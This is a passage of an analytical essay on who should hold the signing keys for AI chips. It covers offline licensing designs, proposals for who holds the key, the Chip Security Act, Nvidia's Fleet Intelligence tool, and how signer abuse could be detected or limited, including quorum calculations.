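In the EU, QWAC providers must pass audits and answer to a supervisor, while Kazakhstan's scheme had no comparable outside check. There is no sign that the EU wants to intercept anyone's traffic, but Kazakhstan's government openly wanted to inspect it.

Kazakhstan's scheme was easy to block because its law bound internet providers but not browser makers. Google and Mozilla could blacklist the root without notifying a supervisor or justifying themselves to anyone. A government with the same aims would be more effective if it copied Articles 45 and 45a without the recital. If browser makers obeyed, its root would work on every device, with no text messages and nothing for users to install. A country of Kazakhstan's size might struggle to make Google comply, but the EU is too large a market for a browser maker to abandon easily, and so are several countries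 with weaker courts.

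## A government-held signing key for AI chips

A browser maker can drop a signer by changing its own software. Several proposals for controlling artificial intelligence (AI) would instead put the trusted key in hardware. AI chips, the data-centre processors that train and run AI systems, would work only with a recent signature from an authority, often a government. Nobody is known to have run such a system for AI chips, so there are no incidents to study, and the certificate cases offer only analogies.

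### How a licence keeps a chip running

Chips already check signatures on firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls them. The manufacturer fixes a public key in the chip, and the chip runs only firmware signed with the matching private key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the iPhone as an everyday example of such on-chip controls.

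An operating licence goes further because it expires. The chip needs a new signature every few days or weeks and slows down or stops without one. This is often called offline licensing because the chip can check the signature without a network connection, and someone could deliver the licence on a storage device.

A detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It works like this:

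1. A small circuit on the chip generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, who holds the private key.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The circuit checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring, then adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's work.

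The nonce is different every time, so an owner can't reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie wanted a chip that stops by default because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in an unknown, shielded building.

Each chip would contain thousands of these circuits, each controlling a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to get around most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

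He had earlier proposed a firmware version, which would be faster to introduce. It would need chips that verify their firmware, refuse to return to older versions and have secure memory. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 meets these requirements. But a skilled attacker with physical access may need to defeat only one mechanism.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would give the signer broader powers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the idea as a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and an extra processor that checks how people use the chip. According to the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the checks would run in a certified layer of firmware. Whoever certifies that layer can presumably change the rules the chip enforces, while a licence signer can only grant or refuse a licence.

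### Who would hold the key

The proposals differ on who should hold the key, and some leave the question for later. CNAS suggests the manufacturer or a regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers a national regulator or a treaty body, which would set computation quotas and renew licences according to "current risk levels, legal status, or compliance". Petrie leaves the decision outside the scope of his paper but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers control by several parties in a group of allied states and compares this to "distributing a veto".

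*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the licence key is the governing authority, and that custody of the key is "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". The holder could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must agree. India's CA licences support the argument, because in practice they let the licensed CAs vouch for any website.

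There is a good case for giving the key to a state. Governments already decide who may buy advanced chips but have little control over a chip once it leaves the country. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an Indian news report, reports a senator's claim that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had made deals worth more than $100 million each. With licences, a government could make a smuggled chip useless within days.

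Licences could also make export controls more targeted. CNAS argues that officials could permit more sales if they could later cut off a buyer who broke the terms. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would make offline licensing one possible condition of export. Supporters of international limits on AI want the same power for emergencies. *Toward a Global Regime* calls it a "controllable pause button" for dangerous development.

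The manufacturer is the obvious alternative holder of the key, but it has a financial interest in approving requests. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A state might misuse the key for espionage or under political pressure, but in many countries it must at least answer to courts and a legislature.

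### Law and practice in late 2026

American law doesn't yet require exported AI chips to report their location, let alone obtain a licence to run. The nearest measure is the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced that May with sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported. In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but Eastland's report came before the final text and the votes.

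The most detailed recent text is an amendment that Huizenga offered in June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. This could be any of several things:

- periodic inspections at the approved site
- attestations by an American company, or another reliable body, that all the chips are accounted for
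- location checks, in which the chip answers a message from a trusted server
- another method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it does not ban such a requirement. The department would keep its other export powers, and after a further study it could require enhanced mechanisms, although the same clause would apply to those. The authority for compulsory operating licences would have to come from another law. The amendment doesn't cover chips inside the United States.

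Nvidia has moved in the same direction without waiting for the Act. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the company said on 30 November it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to run a tool called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source program on the customer's servers collects read-only data and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. On the two newest generations of chips, it also provides cryptographic proof that the components are genuine and correctly configured. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections.

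With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia checks evidence from the chip, whereas under a licensing system the chip checks a signature from an authority. Because Fleet Intelligence is read-only, it can show that a chip has gone missing but can't stop it from working.

No government is publicly known to hold a key that AI chips need in order to run. Manufacturers sign their own firmware, but a government might be able to order a manufacturer to sign something, as it might order a private certificate authority to do.

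### Who would notice an improper signature

The rules for website certificates define mis-issuance fairly precisely. Chips have no such rules yet, but the proposals suggest three ways a signer could abuse its position.

| Improper act | Who gains | Who loses | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licence for a forbidden user | The chip's owner, and perhaps the signer | The public and other states | Insiders, inspectors or spies |
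| Firmware that spies on the owner or disables the chip | The signer | The owner and its customers | The owner, if it can examine the firmware |
| A refusal to sign for political reasons | The signer | The owner | The owner, when the licence runs out |

The certificate system has no good equivalent of a licence issued to a forbidden user. A false certificate for Google is useful only if somebody's browser receives it, and that person may have every reason to complain, which is why key pinning worked. An improper licence goes from the signer to an owner who wants it, and then to a chip that accepts it because the signature is valid, so nobody else has to see it.

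In Petrie's design, a licence is a signature on a random number. It doesn't contain a name, a country or a purpose, so an outsider who obtained a copy couldn't tell whether it was improper. By contrast, Fina's false certificates contained Cloudflare's IP address.

A bill the Senate passed in May would pay 10% to 30% of the resulting fines to people who report illegal chip exports. This could turn some employees of smugglers into informants, but it would do little about a dishonest signer. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties, who are the people most likely to see what a government office has signed. A government licence might also be a complete defence for the exporter, in which case there would be no fine to share.

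Malicious firmware resembles a false certificate more closely, because the victim may come across it. CNAS says that on-chip controls don't need secret monitoring or back doors, which is true of a well-designed system. But CNAS also considers it an advantage that users would have "no choice but to update" when someone finds a flaw in the firmware. A signer could use the same power to force a harmful update on all users, or on a single customer while sending everyone else a clean version.

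A chip's owner would notice a refusal to sign immediately, but might struggle to prove that it was improper. If the signer may consider "current risk levels", as *Toward a Global Regime* proposes, it can describe almost any refusal as a safety decision. Nobody could distinguish a political refusal from ordinary enforcement unless the signer published its criteria and had to give reasons for its refusals.

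### Who could punish the signer

Browser makers were effective checks on government certificate authorities partly because they were foreign. The French, Indian and Chinese governments had no direct control over the code that Google put in Chrome. For a chip, the nearest equivalent to the browser maker is the manufacturer, and Nvidia is an American company that depends on American export permits. If the Commerce Department held the key and misused it, Nvidia would have to defy its own government to protect a customer in a country such as Malaysia.

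It probably wouldn't. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement the day before its executives were due to begin three days of congressional hearings on export controls. But Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed another chip bill from the defence package. A manufacturer with that much influence could probably weaken a bad licensing law before it passed. Once the law was in force, though, the manufacturer couldn't block the regulator as Google blocked India's intermediates, because its chips would require the regulator's signature.

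Allied governments might do better. CNAS points out that the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips lies in a small number of allied countries, and it names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important. It uses this to show that few countries would have to cooperate, but this also gives each of them some leverage. Taiwan, for example, could refuse to let its factories make chips that only Washington could license. This threat would be most useful before the first such chip existed. Afterwards it would affect only later generations, and carrying it out would hurt Taiwan's own industry.

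Customers could also buy chips from another country, and CNAS warns that heavy-handed export controls already risk pushing American firms out of supply chains. But buyers would need a comparable chip, and switching could take years.

### When trust in the key is lost

A website can usually replace a distrusted certificate quickly with one from another CA. Mozilla could also refuse CNNIC's new certificates while continuing to accept the old ones. Neither remedy suits a chip whose licences expire every few days and whose hardware is built to accept only one signer.

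Petrie wired in the public key to prevent accidental or deliberate misconfiguration. This is a sensible choice because it also stops a smuggler from substituting his own key, but it means the owner can't substitute one either. If a thief copies the private key, he can issue valid licences for as long as the chips last. If every copy of the private key is lost, the chips stop working for good. Petrie discusses both dangers and recommends encrypted backups in several places, secure hardware for the keys and strict physical access controls.

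Those precautions don't address abuse by the signer itself. An owner who no longer trusts the signer can't instruct the chips to ignore it. If the owner stops requesting licences, the chips stop when their allowances run out, or immediately if they lose power. Distrust would therefore ruin an investment that can run to billions of dollars and leave the signer almost unaffected, whereas in the certificate cases it hurt the CA and some of its customers.

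A manufacturer could build a second public key into the chips and give the matching private key to a different authority. The chips would then keep working if the original signer refused to renew their licences for political reasons. But if either authority could sign alone, a forbidden user would only need to persuade the more careless one, as with certificate authorities.

In a firmware-based design, an update could replace the licence key, so withdrawing trust from that key would be less drastic. Whoever signs the firmware, currently the manufacturer, would then have final authority. That might protect a buyer from a rogue regulator, but not from a government that could give orders to both the regulator and the manufacturer.

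Older chips would be unaffected, since they have no such circuits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that they will keep working for years with few or no guarantees. This would limit the effects of losing trust in the key, but it would also mean that licensing controlled only part of the world's AI computing for some time.

### Narrower keys, logs and inspectors

One possible lesson from the certificate system is to limit what each key can do. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that someone who steals one key can license only that batch. This limits the damage from theft but not abuse by an office that holds all the keys.

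*Resourced Authority* proposes a more useful limit. Each licence would contain a computation budget and an expiry date, and the hardware would cap the budget any licence could grant. This resembles a browser's name constraint on a certificate authority. The cap would prevent a signer from giving a favoured user unlimited computing power, although the chip still couldn't check whether that user was allowed to have any.

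Separating the keys for licences and firmware would also help, because a regulator that decides who may use a chip doesn't need the power to change how the chip works. *Toward a Global Regime* mentions that a chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping. A guaranteed minimum speed would do less damage if a government refused a licence for political reasons, but it would also let smuggled chips keep working slowly.

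Public logs would work well for firmware. If chips rejected any firmware without proof of logging, as Chrome does with certificates, a signer couldn't secretly send a special version to one customer. There are few firmware releases, they apply to many chips, and thousands of owners would have a reason to examine them.

Licences are harder to log. Petrie's example of a million chips, each with a thousand circuits that renew twice a day, implies two billion licences a day. Grouping them by chip would make this manageable, but an entry would be useful only if it identified the chip and its owner. Companies would object to publishing how much computing they have. The *flex HEGs memo* presents the lack of need for a central register of chips as an advantage of its scheme. A log open only to inspectors would be a reasonable compromise. It should also record licence requests, because a refusal would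 otherwise leave no trace.

Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting chips in the wrong hands than auditors have of detecting a single false certificate, because a forbidden AI project may need thousands of chips. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. An inspector could ask registered owners to produce *n* chips chosen at random, and an owner's failure to produce one would indicate a problem. If 10,000 out of a million chips (1%) were in the wrong hands, the chance of picking at least one of them would be about 1 − 0.99^*n*, or 95% for 300 chips.

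Inspection depends on the list of chips, which an inspector should get from the factory because a dishonest signer could leave out the chips it wanted to hide. The visits must also be unpredictable. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, points out that the version of the Act passed by the House committee allows "periodic" inspections, and that a predictable schedule gives owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

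The greater difficulty is getting inspectors in. A government that has licensed chips for a secret programme of its own will cite national security to keep them out, as ANSSI did over its audits. Foreign or international inspectors would need a right of entry under a treaty. CNAS hopes that on-chip mechanisms will allow something more flexible than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it considers slow and complex. That may be possible for checking companies, but checking the signer itself seems to require human inspectors whom the signer can't dismiss.

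### Requiring several signers

Petrie also suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the key. Suppose that five authorities each hold a share, any three can issue a licence, and each one independently approves an improper request with probability 0.1. The request succeeds if three, four or all five approve it:

P = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

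That is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single signer. Even when a request gets through, the licence lasts only days, so a forbidden user would have to succeed repeatedly.

The calculation is correct only if the signers make their mistakes independently. A government that wants an improper licence can deliberately give the same order to every signer it controls, so their approvals would not be independent mistakes. The next table assumes that those signers always obey and that each of the others still approves with probability 0.1.

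| Signers under the government's orders | Chance that its improper request succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One | 5.2% |
| Two | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 100% |

If all five signers answer to one government, the 0.9% figure doesn't apply, and the arrangement offers no protection against that government, however many ministries take part. Five domestic signers would still help against theft and carelessness, and someone in one of the five offices might refuse to sign or talk to a journalist.

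Requiring more signatures makes improper licences rarer but wrongful refusals more common. Suppose each signer also independently refuses a proper request with probability 0.1.

| Signatures required | Improper request approved | Proper request refused |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

With a unanimous rule, any one state could shut down every chip in the system. Even at a 0.9% refusal rate, an owner who had to renew daily would lose about three days a year, if the signers judged each request separately. Requiring three of five signers seems the best of these rules, provided no government controls more than one signer. A government that controlled three could issue and refuse licences as it liked.

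### The objections of makers and buyers

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers makes Foster's account more believable.

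Licensing chips is much harder than tracking them, and the technical objection to it is stronger. CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers don't normally design these security features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. A licence key would also be a new target, since an enemy who destroyed it could disable a country's AI chips without going near them.

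Foreign buyers have more to fear than manufacturers do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks could help buyers by letting them prove that they hadn't passed their chips on. That is a fair argument for tools like Fleet Intelligence, though TecnoAndroid reports that even these raise practical questions for European cloud companies. The argument applies poorly to a licence, which gives buyers no such proof and lets a foreign official turn off their data centres.

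A later paper by CNAS (2024) accepts that hardware controls can be good or bad, and gives Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that puts the customer's security and privacy first, as a good example. A licence key held by a government would put the government's interests first. *Trusted Chips*, from CSIS, another American think tank, criticises the lack of a clear definition of a "trusted" chip. Part of the difficulty is that trust depends on who is judging the chip. If the US government trusts a chip because it can switch the chip off, a buyer in Beijing, or even Paris, has good reason to avoid it.

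CNAS adds that governments needn't use the features as soon as chips contain them, and could keep them in reserve for new threats. This may reassure manufacturers, but a buyer would still own a chip that a future administration could disable. Buyers would be better protected if they had a share in the signing. However, the users a government wants to stop may well be in the buyer's own country, which would give that government a strong reason to refuse the buyer a share.
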